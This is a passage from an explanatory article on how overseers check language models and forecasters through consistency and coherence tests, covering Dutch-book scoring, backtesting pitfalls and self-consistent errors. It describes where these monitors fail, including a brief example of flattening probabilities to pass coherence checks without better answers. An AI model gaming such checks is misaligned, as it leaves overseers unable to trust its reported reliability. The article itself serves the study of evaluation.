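| Symmetry | Alter something irrelevant | None | Rotate a pawnless chessboard |
| Monotonicity | Move along a scale | It moves in only one direction | Ask about a sports record in later years |
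| Forced step | Take a step that involves no choice | None | Play the only legal move |
| Dominance | Make a case worse in one respect and better in none | It can't become more favourable | Add a felony to a criminal record |

A tester still has to know the domain well enough to see where a rule stops applying. A chess position with castling rights is not equivalent to its left-right reflection, and the original position had castling rights in 349 of the 500 reflected pairs that Hu and colleagues used. They kept only pairs that Stockfish scored about equally, so the rule is approximate for those 349 pairs. In medicine, a mirrored chest X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side, so a model should not read it the same way as the original.

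Dominance rules can also have exceptions that a beginner would miss. Replacing a rook with a queen can sometimes make a position worse, though Méndez and colleagues assumed it never could. Players occasionally turn a pawn into a rook instead of a queen because the queen would leave the opponent with no legal move, which would end the game in a draw.

A tester can sometimes avoid an exception to a check by asking a different question. Earlier studies asked whether a suspect would commit another crime within two years. Fluri and colleagues thought it conceivable, though unlikely, that this risk falls after a certain number of offences. They asked about bail instead, because it would be unfair to grant a suspect bail because of an extra crime, whatever the risk of reoffending.

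### Tests written by machines

Writing thousands of test questions by hand takes a long time, so researchers increasingly leave this to language models. If a model changes the meaning of a question while rewording it, the test will raise false alarms. One example Fluri and colleagues give for their paraphrase check asks whether armed conflict between the United States and China will cause at least 100 deaths before 2050. A supposedly equivalent version asks about 100 "casualties", a word that usually includes the wounded, so a good forecaster could give it a higher probability and fail the test. Fluri and colleagues checked the paraphrases by hand but acknowledge that they may have missed some faulty ones.

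*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes an automatic filter for such mistakes. A language model estimates the probability that the original sentence implies the new one and the probability of the reverse, and the filter uses the lower of the two. If "at least 100 deaths" becomes "at least 100 casualties", the original implies the new sentence but not the reverse, so the second probability should be low and the filter should reject the pair.

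Such filters may have to discard a lot. For the benchmark of small models described earlier, Feng had a language model write 1,697 paraphrases, translations and negations. The same model rejected 529 of them on review, and Claude rejected 345 more, which left 823, fewer than half. People have only spot-checked these.

*SANE* (2026), which generates tests for AI judges, breaks the problem into three steps. In one of its tests, a model adds belittling remarks to a text, and the judge must not give the longer text a lower score for toxicity. Such a test is valid only if the rule fits what the judge is supposed to measure (A), the new text really contains the intended change (Z), and the expected relation holds for that text (I). The share of valid tests is therefore

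P(A) × P(Z given A) × P(I given A and Z).

If each of these probabilities were 90 percent, only 73 percent of the tests would be valid, so a judge could fail a fifth of them without making a mistake.

A model that writes its own test may make it too easy. GPT-4 wrote some of the questions that Fluri and colleagues used to test it, and they think this probably led them to underestimate its errors.

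### Forecasts that change the outcome

The proof that a violation reveals an error assumes that the right answer doesn't depend on the model's output. Some forecasts break this assumption. Suppose a widely trusted model forecasts the probability that a bank will fail. If the published forecast is 5 percent, customers leave their money in the bank, and the risk is 5 percent. If the published forecast is 90 percent, they rush to withdraw it, and the risk rises to 90 percent. Either forecast would be accurate once published.

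A tester might ask two copies of the model the same question in different words and get forecasts of 5 percent and 90 percent. The paraphrase check would report an error, although each forecast would have been right if the model had published it. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't allow for questions with several self-fulfilling answers. The same problem arises when people use the checks to make decisions, because if an overseer rejects a recommended action over inconsistent forecasts, nobody will find out what the action would have done.

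## Do forecasters with coherent probabilities forecast better?

As soon as a model makes a set of forecasts, an overseer can check whether they are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. The overseer can't measure their accuracy until the outcomes are known. If more coherent forecasters were also more accurate, overseers could use coherence as a proxy for accuracy on questions about 2035 or 2050. More coherent language models do tend to be more accurate, but when researchers forced a model's forecasts to be coherent, its accuracy didn't reliably improve.

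### Bets that lose whatever happens

The classic argument for coherent probabilities is based on betting. The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched it in 1926, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked it out in 1937. In this argument, a forecaster's probability for an event is the price at which they should be willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 euro if the event happens. For a probability of 0.5, that price is 50 cents.

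Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. A trader sells the forecaster a ticket on each for a total of 1.10 euros, and each ticket pays 1 euro if it wins. Exactly one will win, so the trader keeps 10 cents whatever happens. If the two probabilities added up to 0.90, the trader would buy both tickets instead. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss a Dutch book.

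The trader can also make a sure profit from the forecast that gave Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup and a 40 percent chance of getting through the group. The trader sells the ticket on winning the Cup for 50 cents and buys the ticket on getting through the group for 40. If Argentina wins the tournament, the two payouts cancel, and if it goes out in the group, neither ticket pays. In both cases the trader keeps the 10-cent difference. If Argentina gets through the group and loses later, the trader collects a euro on top of the 10 cents.

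Coherent probabilities never allow a Dutch book, which is a combination of bets that wins in every outcome. At coherent prices, each bet costs its average payout under a single set of probabilities, so any combination of bets has an average profit of zero. A Dutch book would have an average profit above zero. De Finetti also proved the converse, that incoherent probabilities always allow a Dutch book. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use this result to measure incoherence without knowing any outcomes.

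One objection to the betting argument for coherence is that a forecaster can refuse to bet. This matters little here, because a language model has no money to lose and the trader's profit is used only to measure how incoherent the forecasts are.

### Turning the profit into a score

Fluri and colleagues used a different formula for each kind of forecasting check, so nobody could add up or compare the results. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) measures all the checks on one scale, the profit a trader can guarantee by betting against the forecaster.

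The scale needs some limit on the betting. Against a bookmaker who never changes prices, a trader could repeat a winning bet forever, and the smallest incoherence would yield an unlimited profit. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a logarithmic market maker, which adjusts its price as the trader bets. A trader who moves the price of an event from a to p earns

log p − log a if the event happens, and
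log(1 − p) − log(1 − a) if it doesn't.

Moving the price towards the outcome earns money, and moving it away loses money. (The logarithms are natural ones.)

Now let a be the forecast for an event and b the forecast for its negation. The trader moves them to p and 1 − p, which add up to one. The combined profit on the two markets is

2 log p − log a − log(1 − b) if the event happens, and
2 log(1 − p) − log(1 − a) − log b if it doesn't.

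A higher p raises the first amount and lowers the second, so the trader guarantees the most by choosing the p that makes them equal. Solving for p and putting it back gives the guaranteed profit:

V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the products under the roots are 0.20 and 0.30, the roots add up to 0.995, and V is about 0.010. For forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, the products are 0.8811 and 0.0011, the roots add up to 0.972, and V is about 0.057.

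Both pairs miss a sum of one by 0.10, yet the second scores more than five times as high because the score uses logarithms, which measure ratios. The second forecaster gave the negation a probability of 0.01 directly and 0.11 by implication (1 − 0.89), which is eleven times as high. The first forecaster's two figures for the negation were 0.6 and 0.5, and the larger is only 1.2 times the smaller. Somebody deciding whether to insure a house would care a great deal whether the risk was 1 or 11 percent.

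Small gaps between forecasts produce very low scores. A pair of 0.5 and 0.6 just reaches 0.01, the score at which Paleka and colleagues start to count a check as failed. Near the middle of the range, a gap ten times smaller gives a profit about a hundred times smaller, so forecasts of 0.50 and 0.51 score only 0.0001.

The formula also covers conditional probabilities. A forecaster who gives 0.50 to A, and 0.80 to B if A happens, implies a 0.40 probability that both happen. If the forecaster also gives 0.45 for both directly, the trader can substitute 0.40 for a and 0.45 for 1 − b. The score is about 0.003, so the forecaster passes the check. On Fluri and colleagues' scale, the same gap was a strong violation. For most of the other rules the algebra is unwieldy, so a program finds the best prices numerically.

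Paleka and colleagues also use a second measure, which they call frequentist. It is based on a hypothetical honest forecaster who estimates each probability by simulating the world a number of times and counting how often the event happens. These estimates scatter around the true value, and less so when the probability is near 0 or 1. The measure divides the size of a violation by the scatter this forecaster would show. A check fails if the violation is larger than chance could plausibly produce with 400 simulations. The pair of 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.14, just above the threshold of 0.129, and the pair of 0.89 and 0.01 scores about 0.30.

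### Ten rules, eight models

To test whether coherence correlates with accuracy, Paleka and colleagues needed questions with known outcomes that were not in the models' training data. They took 242 from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where people forecast events, and had language models write 1,000 more from news articles published in July and August 2024. News articles mostly report things that happened, so the answer to questions based on them tends to be yes. To balance the answers, a model wrote variants with a different country or company. An AI search service looked up the outcomes, with an error rate below 5 percent.

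GPT-4o then combined the questions into groups linked by a rule. It first rated how relevant two questions were to each other, because a forecast of one thing conditional on something unrelated, such as SpaceX's value conditional on Sri Lanka's rice harvest, is rarely useful. A further call checked the logic. Its instructions include a warning, for example, that half the world's population living in Asia in 2050 doesn't imply that Asia will have three billion residents, because the world's population in 2050 is unknown.

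Eight models from 2024, some with and some without written reasoning, forecast each question in a group separately. Most received 500 groups for each rule. Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's incoherence with its Brier score, the mean squared difference between its forecasts and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. The researchers left out forecasters that scored above 0.25, the score for always forecasting 0.5.

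The table shows the correlations for the trader's profit. A positive number means that the more coherent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Rule | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| A and its negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A reworded question gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, A is no likelier than B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "A and B" lies within the limits that A and B set | 0.68 | 0.54 |
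| "A or B" lies within the limits that A and B set | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| A plus B equals "A and B" plus "A or B" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| A times "B given A" equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| A equals its average over B and not B | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With the frequentist measure, the correlations for all ten rules together were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66.

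The rules aren't interchangeable. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything, as Feng's reference model does with yes-or-no questions, passes seven of the ten. That forecaster fails the rule with three events, the rule about "B but not A", and the conditional rule, which would require 0.5 times 0.5 to equal 0.5. On the news questions, these three rules had the highest correlations with accuracy. A rule may be informative when a forecaster can't satisfy it by hedging.

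None of the models was close to coherent. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the better reasoning models, failed the negation check on 58 percent of the pairs from forecasting sites and 52 percent of those from the news.

### Is it just that better models are better at everything?

These correlations come from very few forecasters, 14 for the site questions and 12 for the news questions, and several of those are the same model with a different prompt. With 12 independent forecasters, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to pass the usual 5 percent test of significance, so the −0.36 for negation and the 0.49 for all ten rules could easily be chance. The 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations for single rules (ten rules, two sets of questions, two measures), and the highest of that many will usually overstate the rule's true correlation. But the conditional rule's correlation was at least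 0.69 in all four combinations of question set and measure.

The bigger worry is that a more capable model will be better at arithmetic, reading questions and forecasting, so coherence and accuracy rise together without either causing the other. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this. For comparison, they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and got 0.55 for the site questions and 0.38 for the news questions. Coherence correlated somewhat more strongly with the Brier scores on both sets, which is mildly encouraging, but with a dozen forecasters the differences are too small to show that it predicts accuracy better. If coherence is mainly a sign of general ability, an overseer could rank models by a general test instead of checking their consistency.

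Andrews and Sarkar found an even closer link among 15 newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. They showed each model a stock's returns over the past 60 days and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in one of four ranges, or in any combination of ranges. That makes 14 questions per stock and day. They kept the prices fixed, rather than using a market maker that moves its prices, and capped the trader's total stake at 1.

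In one case, a model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to either of the two, though the first two add up to only 0.7833. By buying a third of a ticket on each of the first two and selling a third of a ticket on the combination, the trader locks in a profit of about 0.011. Moving each probability by at most this amount can make the whole set coherent, and no smaller limit would be enough. Used as a score, the profit is 0.05 whether a model gives an event and its negation 0.5 and 0.6 or 0.89 and 0.01, whereas Paleka's measure scores these two pairs differently.

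The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. But the models' rankings on the two measures were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Part of the link between coherence and accuracy follows from the arithmetic of the Brier score. Andrews and Sarkar scored accuracy on the same forecasts that they tested for coherence, and an incoherent forecast gets a worse Brier score than some coherent alternative whatever happens. For Mistral's model, this avoidable penalty is at least 0.003, while the best and worst models differ by 0.019. Next-day stock returns are also very hard to predict, so a model can hardly do better than to report how often past returns fell in each range. A model that does this carefully will both be coherent and get a good Brier score. The link may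 well be weaker for forecasts of elections or wars.

### Forcing forecasts to be coherent

A better test is to change the coherence of a model's forecasts without changing the model. Paleka and colleagues did this with a program, ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, it writes related questions and asks the model to forecast them all. It then adjusts the forecasts to the consistent probabilities that a trader would choose if they were market prices, and returns the adjusted forecast for the original question. For example, forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation become about 0.45 and 0.55, so the program returns 0.45 for the event.

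This doesn't guarantee coherence even on the targeted rule. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording of it, and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording. Asked the first question, the program combines the first two probabilities into 0.55. Asked the second, it combines the second and third into 0.65. Applying the program to its own output several times shrinks the difference, but with all ten rules, one question takes 49 calls to the model, and each further application multiplies that number by 49. Four applications would cost about $2,500 per question even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini, so Paleka and colleagues tried only a few rules.

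The table gives their results for GPT-4o-mini on the news questions after four rounds. The first three numeric columns show the average guaranteed profit, and lower is better in every column.

| Forecasts adjusted for | Negation | Conditional | All ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.036 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Rewording | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
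| Negation and rewording | 0.003 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Average over B and not B | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Adjusting for negation nearly eliminated negation violations, but it more than doubled conditional violations and made the forecasts less accurate. An overseer who checked only negation would have seen a big improvement even though the forecaster had got worse. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency with rules it doesn't target.

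The last row looks better than that verdict suggests, since both total incoherence and the Brier score fell. But that adjustment, like the one for rewording, combines several of the model's answers, and averaging tends to make forecasts more accurate anyway. Paleka and colleagues made no comparison with plain averaging, so the gain in accuracy may not come from coherence.

These results don't contradict the mathematics. Replacing incoherent forecasts with suitable coherent ones is certain to improve their total score, but it can make individual forecasts worse. Suppose the earlier forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation are moved to 0.45 and 0.55. If the event happens, the squared error of the first forecast rises from 0.25 to 0.3025, and that of the second falls from 0.36 to 0.3025, so the total drops from 0.61 to 0.605. If the event doesn't happen, the total drops from 0.41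 to 0.405. The total improves by only 0.005 in either case, and the forecast that somebody wanted may get worse. If a model handles negated questions badly, blending in its answer to the negation will make its better forecast less accurate.

### Where the accuracy comes from

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an overseer should look at why two forecasts conflict before changing either. In its example, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning by at least 1 percent of the vote and a 50 percent chance of winning by at least 5 percent. Setting both to 45 percent restores coherence. This improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50 and 40 percent, but if they are 40 and 30 percent, the first forecast was right and the change makes it worse. The overseer can't distinguish these cases from the numbers alone, but might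 be able to from the reasoning behind them, for instance if the forecaster used polls for one forecast and overlooked them for the other.

Yuan and colleagues start with forecasts by GPT-5.1, which can search the web. A second, smaller model then reads the forecasts and reasoning for a whole group of related questions and revises each forecast. They trained this second model to be accurate and coherent and to stay close to the original forecasts, and tested it on 1,587 questions from May to July 2026. The table compares it with other ways of revising the same forecasts.

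| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in sums that should equal 1 | Change in ordering violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained second model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Averaging ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Moving to the nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Two methods removed all the violations, but one of them made the forecasts less accurate. Averaging ten runs removed only about half of the incoherence but produced more accurate forecasts than either method. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their trained model, its gain shrank from 9.3 to 2.7 percent, about the same as the gain from mechanical repair. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from pooling evidence that the forecaster had gathered for different questions. Incoherence is useful as a sign that there is evidence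 to pool.

Coherence can also follow from better forecasting. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 52,000 questions from past news, rewarding it for accuracy and well-calibrated confidence. They report that its long-term predictions also became much more consistent. This result fits the pattern among models and the failures of ArbitrageForecaster if understanding the world better improves both accuracy and consistency, while adjusting a forecaster's probabilities improves only consistency.

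Andrews and Sarkar show that coherence can be superficial. When they asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in one prompt instead of separately, its incoherence almost vanished, although the combined prompt added no information about the stock. Mentioning that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent increased its incoherence. Random variation explains little of this, since 95 percent of the model's answers were identical in five repeated runs. A coherence score therefore depends on how the questions are asked as well as on the model, so an overseer comparing two models has to ask both in the same way.

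### Why not test on past questions?

Researchers can also test a model's accuracy by backtesting, which means asking it about events that have already happened but came after its training. This seems simpler than inferring accuracy from coherence, which is only an indirect sign of it, but backtesting can make a forecaster look more accurate than it is. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this can happen.

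The choice of questions can reveal the answer. In 2021, it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Anyone given that question in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so nobody could yet know that the answer was yes. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one widely used set had this kind of flaw, as did at least 10 percent in another.

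Search engines can also leak information from after the date a forecast is supposed to be made. Some pages change after their official publication date, and search rankings reflect current interests. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returns the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. Even without a search engine, a model's training data may include events after its stated cutoff. GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, but when the prompt gave the cutoff as November, it produced the right date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October. A model can also find and copy people's forecasts on betting sites, which makes comparing it with those people circular.

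A backtest may even reward a bad forecaster for being coherent. Suppose that in September 2024, before the presidential election, a forecaster has to answer questions about American politics in 2025. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners. A gambler treats one candidate's victory as certain and answers all the questions accordingly. The gambler's forecasts can be perfectly coherent, and they have about a one-in-two chance of topping the ranking. If developers test many models on the same period, the top-ranked model may simply be the one whose bias happened to match events.

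The average Brier score can also undervalue skill at predicting rare events. Suppose 50 questions have even odds and 50 are about events with a 5 percent chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the even-odds questions scores 0.125. Another who knows only the 5 percent base rate for the rare events, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-odds questions, gets a better (lower) score of about 0.10, even though the rare events may matter most.

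These problems also affect the evidence on whether coherent forecasters forecast better. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues validated their checks against this kind of backtest, and *Pitfalls*, which shares two authors with that work, criticises their method of writing questions from later news reports. Yuan and colleagues used questions published after both models' release and kept betting sites out of the search results, but they too relied on date filters. Coherence checks have no answer key that could leak, but leaked knowledge can still distort them, because a model that has memorised the outcomes will answer 0 or 1 every time and be perfectly coherent.

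The cleanest test is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes. Metaculus has done this in four quarterly tournaments between AI systems and its best human forecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which summarises eleven analyses by the site, the humans won each quarter by a large margin and were still ahead of every individual system in May 2026. But a quarterly tournament can't measure how well anyone forecasts ten years ahead.

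### Questions for 2028

For longer horizons, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues published a benchmark of 900 questions that resolve by or in 2028, which they combined into 3,000 consistency checks, 300 for each rule. One question is whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union before 1 January 2028. They told the model that wrote the questions to write as if it were 1 October 2024, so that no answer would already be obvious then.

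With written reasoning, GPT-4o failed 49 percent of the negation checks, 37 percent of the rewording checks and 66 percent of the conditional checks. It failed only 7 percent of the checks on whether one event implies another, but these are easy to pass because any two forecasts in the right order will do. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's stock return at even longer horizons of two, five and ten years. Its incoherence was three to four times as high as for the next day's return, and about the same at all three horizons.

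Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues call their benchmark the best available proxy for long-term forecasting ability, with many caveats. The main one is that they found the link between coherence and accuracy on questions that resolved in the summer of 2024, and nobody has shown that it holds over several years. Once the benchmark's own questions have resolved, researchers can check whether the coherent forecasts that models made years earlier were more accurate.

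## How often is a consistent answer wrong?

Exam questions have known answers, unlike a forecast for 2028, so researchers can use them to count how many wrong answers a consistency check accepts. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) did this with GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*. They asked each question in several forms to check whether the answers agreed, and 60 percent of the models' wrong answers passed.

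### Two thousand wrong answers about finance

Zhang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of four sets. Three sets are multiple choice, two from the CFA exams for financial analysts and one from the CMT exam for market technicians. In the fourth, FinQA, the model has to calculate numbers from financial tables.

A language model then rewrote the questions in up to ten ways, with three variants of each kind, and another model checked the variants. Some kinds changed only the wording or format, by reordering or relabelling the options, rewording the wrong ones, paraphrasing the question, or translating it into Spanish, French or German. Others added true background or irrelevant text, swapped symmetric conditions, asked for a different style of reasoning, or turned the question into its opposite.

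The answers to the original question and its three variants get a consistency score,

1 − H / log n, with H = −(the sum of p log p over the different answers),

where n is the number of answers and p is the share of them that are the same. Four identical answers score 1, and four different ones score 0. Zhang and colleagues called a score of 0.8 or more consistent. The table shows all 23,170 observations.

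| | Consistent | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 19,579 | 1,577 |
| Wrong | 1,213 | 801 |

Of all the answers, 2,014 (8.7 percent) were wrong. An overseer who accepted only the consistent answers would accept 20,792, and 5.8 percent of those are wrong. This filter cuts the error rate by a third and sets aside only a tenth of the answers. One in three of the answers it sets aside is wrong, so they are a good place for a reviewer to start. But the accepted answers still contain 1,213 of the 2,014 errors (60 percent). This is a slightly larger share than on the CORD receipts, where the arithmetic checks missed 14 of every 26 faulty receipts (54 percent).

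These counts are less precise than they look. All the observations come from 800 questions, so a question that a model always gets wrong can count dozens of times.

### Why a stricter threshold hardly helps

When Zhang and colleagues raised the consistency threshold from 0.5 to 1, consistent errors fell only from 7.2 to 5.05 percent of all observations, and the rate hardly changed above a threshold of 0.6. They conclude that these errors are not borderline cases.

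The scoring formula explains part of this. With four answers, the score can take only five values. The score is 0.59 when three answers agree and one differs, and lower for every other split. Any threshold between 0.6 and 1 therefore requires all four answers to match, and the check can be made stricter only by asking more variants.

The formula also affects the paper's finding that 77.7 percent of the consistent errors (942 of 1,213) were identical wrong answers across all the variants. The same number, 942, came from the three multiple-choice sets, where a score above 0.8 requires identical answers. The other 271 came from FinQA, where a model can write the same number in several ways. About 1,170 of the 1,213 had a perfect consistency score, so the model probably repeated one wrong answer in closer to 96 percent of them.

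| Question set | Wrong answers | Of these, consistent |
|---|---|---|
| CFA Level 1 | 515 | 248 (48%) |
| CFA Level 2 | 542 | 317 (58%) |
| CMT | 630 | 377 (60%) |
| FinQA | 327 | 271 (83%) |

No single kind of rewording caused the problem, so an overseer couldn't fix the check by leaving one out. Giving the same answer to a question and its opposite counts as agreement, even though it breaks a logical rule. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a model that fails on the opposite questions may not have noticed that the meaning had changed.

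Adding a second model doesn't solve the problem either. On the 4,264 observations the two models shared, both were consistently wrong 159 times. Zhang and colleagues compare this with the 45 shared errors they would expect if the models failed independently. However, the 45 appears to cover shared errors of every kind, consistent or not, and the models had 282 of those, so the excess is probably larger than the comparison suggests. As with the other models that share mistakes, some of the overlap arises because some questions are harder than others.

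### The same filter on harder questions

The 5.8 percent is not a property of consistency checks in general. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong before filtering, w the share of wrong answers that pass, and r the share of right answers that pass. Among the accepted answers, the share that are wrong is

ew / (ew + (1 − e)r).

In the finance test, e was 0.087, w was 0.60 and r was 0.93, so about 5.8 percent of the accepted answers were wrong. If a model got half the questions wrong and w and r stayed the same, 39 percent of the accepted answers would be wrong. An overseer without ground truth doesn't know e, so they can't tell which of these situations applies.

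Ding (2026) studied harder questions in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* For a course assignment, 53 graduate students asked OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 models questions and collected 50 answers to each one. Agreement is the share of those 50 answers that match the most common one. The table shows the results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option science questions. The last two columns cover only questions with at least 80 percent agreement.

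| Model | Wrong, all questions | Share with high agreement | Wrong, high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

For GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, accepting only high-agreement answers lowers the error rate only from 52 to 48 percent. By these figures, about 71 percent of its wrong answers and 83 percent of its right ones pass the filter. The model repeats its answers so often that agreement is only weak evidence that an answer is right. Ding mentions training on human feedback as a possible cause, since it can concentrate a model's probability on a single answer without making that answer more likely to be correct. The experiment didn't test this.

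Across all the models and both sets of questions (the other was competition mathematics), the rank correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. A smaller test of Anthropic's models, with 48 science questions and ten answers to each, had similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 gave more consistent answers than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 36 percent of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20 percent of Sonnet's.

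Some of the agreement came from the position of the options rather than their content. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions twice and drew 50 answers for each order. GPT-4.1's most common answer was the same option in all three orders for only 56 percent of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35 percent. Both models also avoided the option in position D. An overseer who repeats a question word for word will mistake this position bias for confidence. Changing the order exposes the bias, which makes the finance test stricter than plain repetition.

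If the answer key is wrong, a model that reliably gives the right answer is marked consistently wrong. Ding found a few questions that seemed ambiguous or mislabelled, including one that the models consistently answered against the key. Such questions will be overrepresented among consistent errors, though they are unlikely to account for most of the 48 percent.

### Errors that every sample repeats

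In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a mistake a self-consistent error if a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 16 times. The model produces one answer by always picking the likeliest next word, and the other 15 with some randomness. Two answers count as the same if a language model judges that each implies the other.

They counted such errors in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on general-knowledge and school science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. So as models grow, repetition misses a larger share of their remaining errors. These models were from 2024, however, and the trend may not continue indefinitely. In the finance test, two fifths of the errors of two much stronger models still varied, although that test also changed the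 questions.

Tan and colleagues then tested several ways to detect errors and scored them by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and both sets of questions.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| How much the meaning varies over ten answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| How probable the model found its own words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
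| The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| A classifier that reads the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a classifier that reads a second model's | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result in the first row is almost true by definition. Tan and colleagues selected these errors because the answers didn't vary, so a method that looks for variation was bound to fail on them. It can even do worse than chance, because some right answers vary and so look more suspicious than the errors. The other rows are more informative, because those methods don't compare repeated answers, yet they also do worse on self-consistent errors. A model that repeats a mistake 16 times tends to give it a high probability and to label it correct when prompted.

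The classifiers do best, but they have to learn from answers already marked as right or wrong, so they are an option only where ground truth can be obtained, even if it is expensive.

A second model helped because it rarely repeated the first model's self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made one, the larger Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6 percent of the time. This seems to contradict the finance test, in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were often consistently wrong on the same questions. Several differences could explain it. Tan's questions were open-ended, so there were many ways to be wrong, while most of the finance questions offered only a few options. The Llama model was also much larger than the Qwen model and probably knew many of the answers that Qwen got wrong. Finally, the finance models were far more capable, and going by Goel and colleagues' results,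 more capable models are more likely to share mistakes.

### A high score for ignoring the question

Agreement is the weakest kind of check, but a larger set of rules may not leave less room for error. On the 50 rules that Feng used, the reference model that ignores its input scored higher for coherence than all 21 real models. Looking at each of the five groups of rules shows why.

Twenty of the rules require an answer to stay the same when someone rewords or relabels the question (15 rules) or asks it alongside other questions (5 rules). A model whose answers don't depend on the question can't break these rules. Another ten require one probability to be at least as high as another. For example, "more than three complaints" can't be likelier than "more than two complaints". The reference model gives both a probability of one half, which satisfies the rule.

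Three rules concern the list of options. If a tester removes one of four teams that could handle a customer's request, the relative chances of the other three must not change. The reference model raises each one's chance from a quarter to a third, so the three remain equally likely.

The last 17 rules require probabilities to add up, and here the reference model finally fails some. It gives the billing team a quarter when asked to choose among four teams, but a half when asked whether the billing team should handle the request. It breaks nine of the 17 and keeps eight, which is 47.1 percent. The overall score is the average of the five groups,

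(100 + 100 + 100 + 100 + 47.1) / 5 = 89.4.

This average gives the three rules about options as much weight as the 17 about sums. If every rule counted equally, the reference model would score 82 and the best real model would fall to about 75, so the order would stay the same.

Another of Feng's reference models assigns probabilities at random for each question. Its accuracy is also at chance level, but its coherence score is only 34.5. Two models with chance-level accuracy can therefore differ by 55 points in coherence.

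A developer could exploit this without changing which answers a model chooses. Flattening a model's probabilities moves them all towards an even split but leaves the same option on top. Suppose a model gives a statement 0.90 and its negation 0.30. These sum to 1.20, which fails the check. Strong flattening (raising each probability to the power of one tenth and rescaling) turns them into about 0.55 and 0.48. They now sum to 1.03, which is within the tolerance of 0.05, and the model still answers yes to the statement and no to the negation. The Brier score would expose this, as Feng points out, because it gets worse when probabilities are flatter than they should be, but calculating it requires ground truth.

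In some cases, a consistency check accepts every possible answer, so passing it provides no information about any model. One rule requires the probability that three statements are all true to be at least the sum of their individual probabilities minus two. If each statement has a probability of 0.5, this minimum is −0.5, which any probability meets. In 84 percent of Feng's tests of the general form of this rule, the minimum was zero or less, so every possible answer passed.

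Among the 21 real models, the more coherent ones were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The link is loose, as it was for forecasters, and comes mostly from differences between types of model. OneJev-4B, the most accurate of the 14 models built on text-generating networks, ranked only tenth of the 21 in coherence.

### Right answers that change

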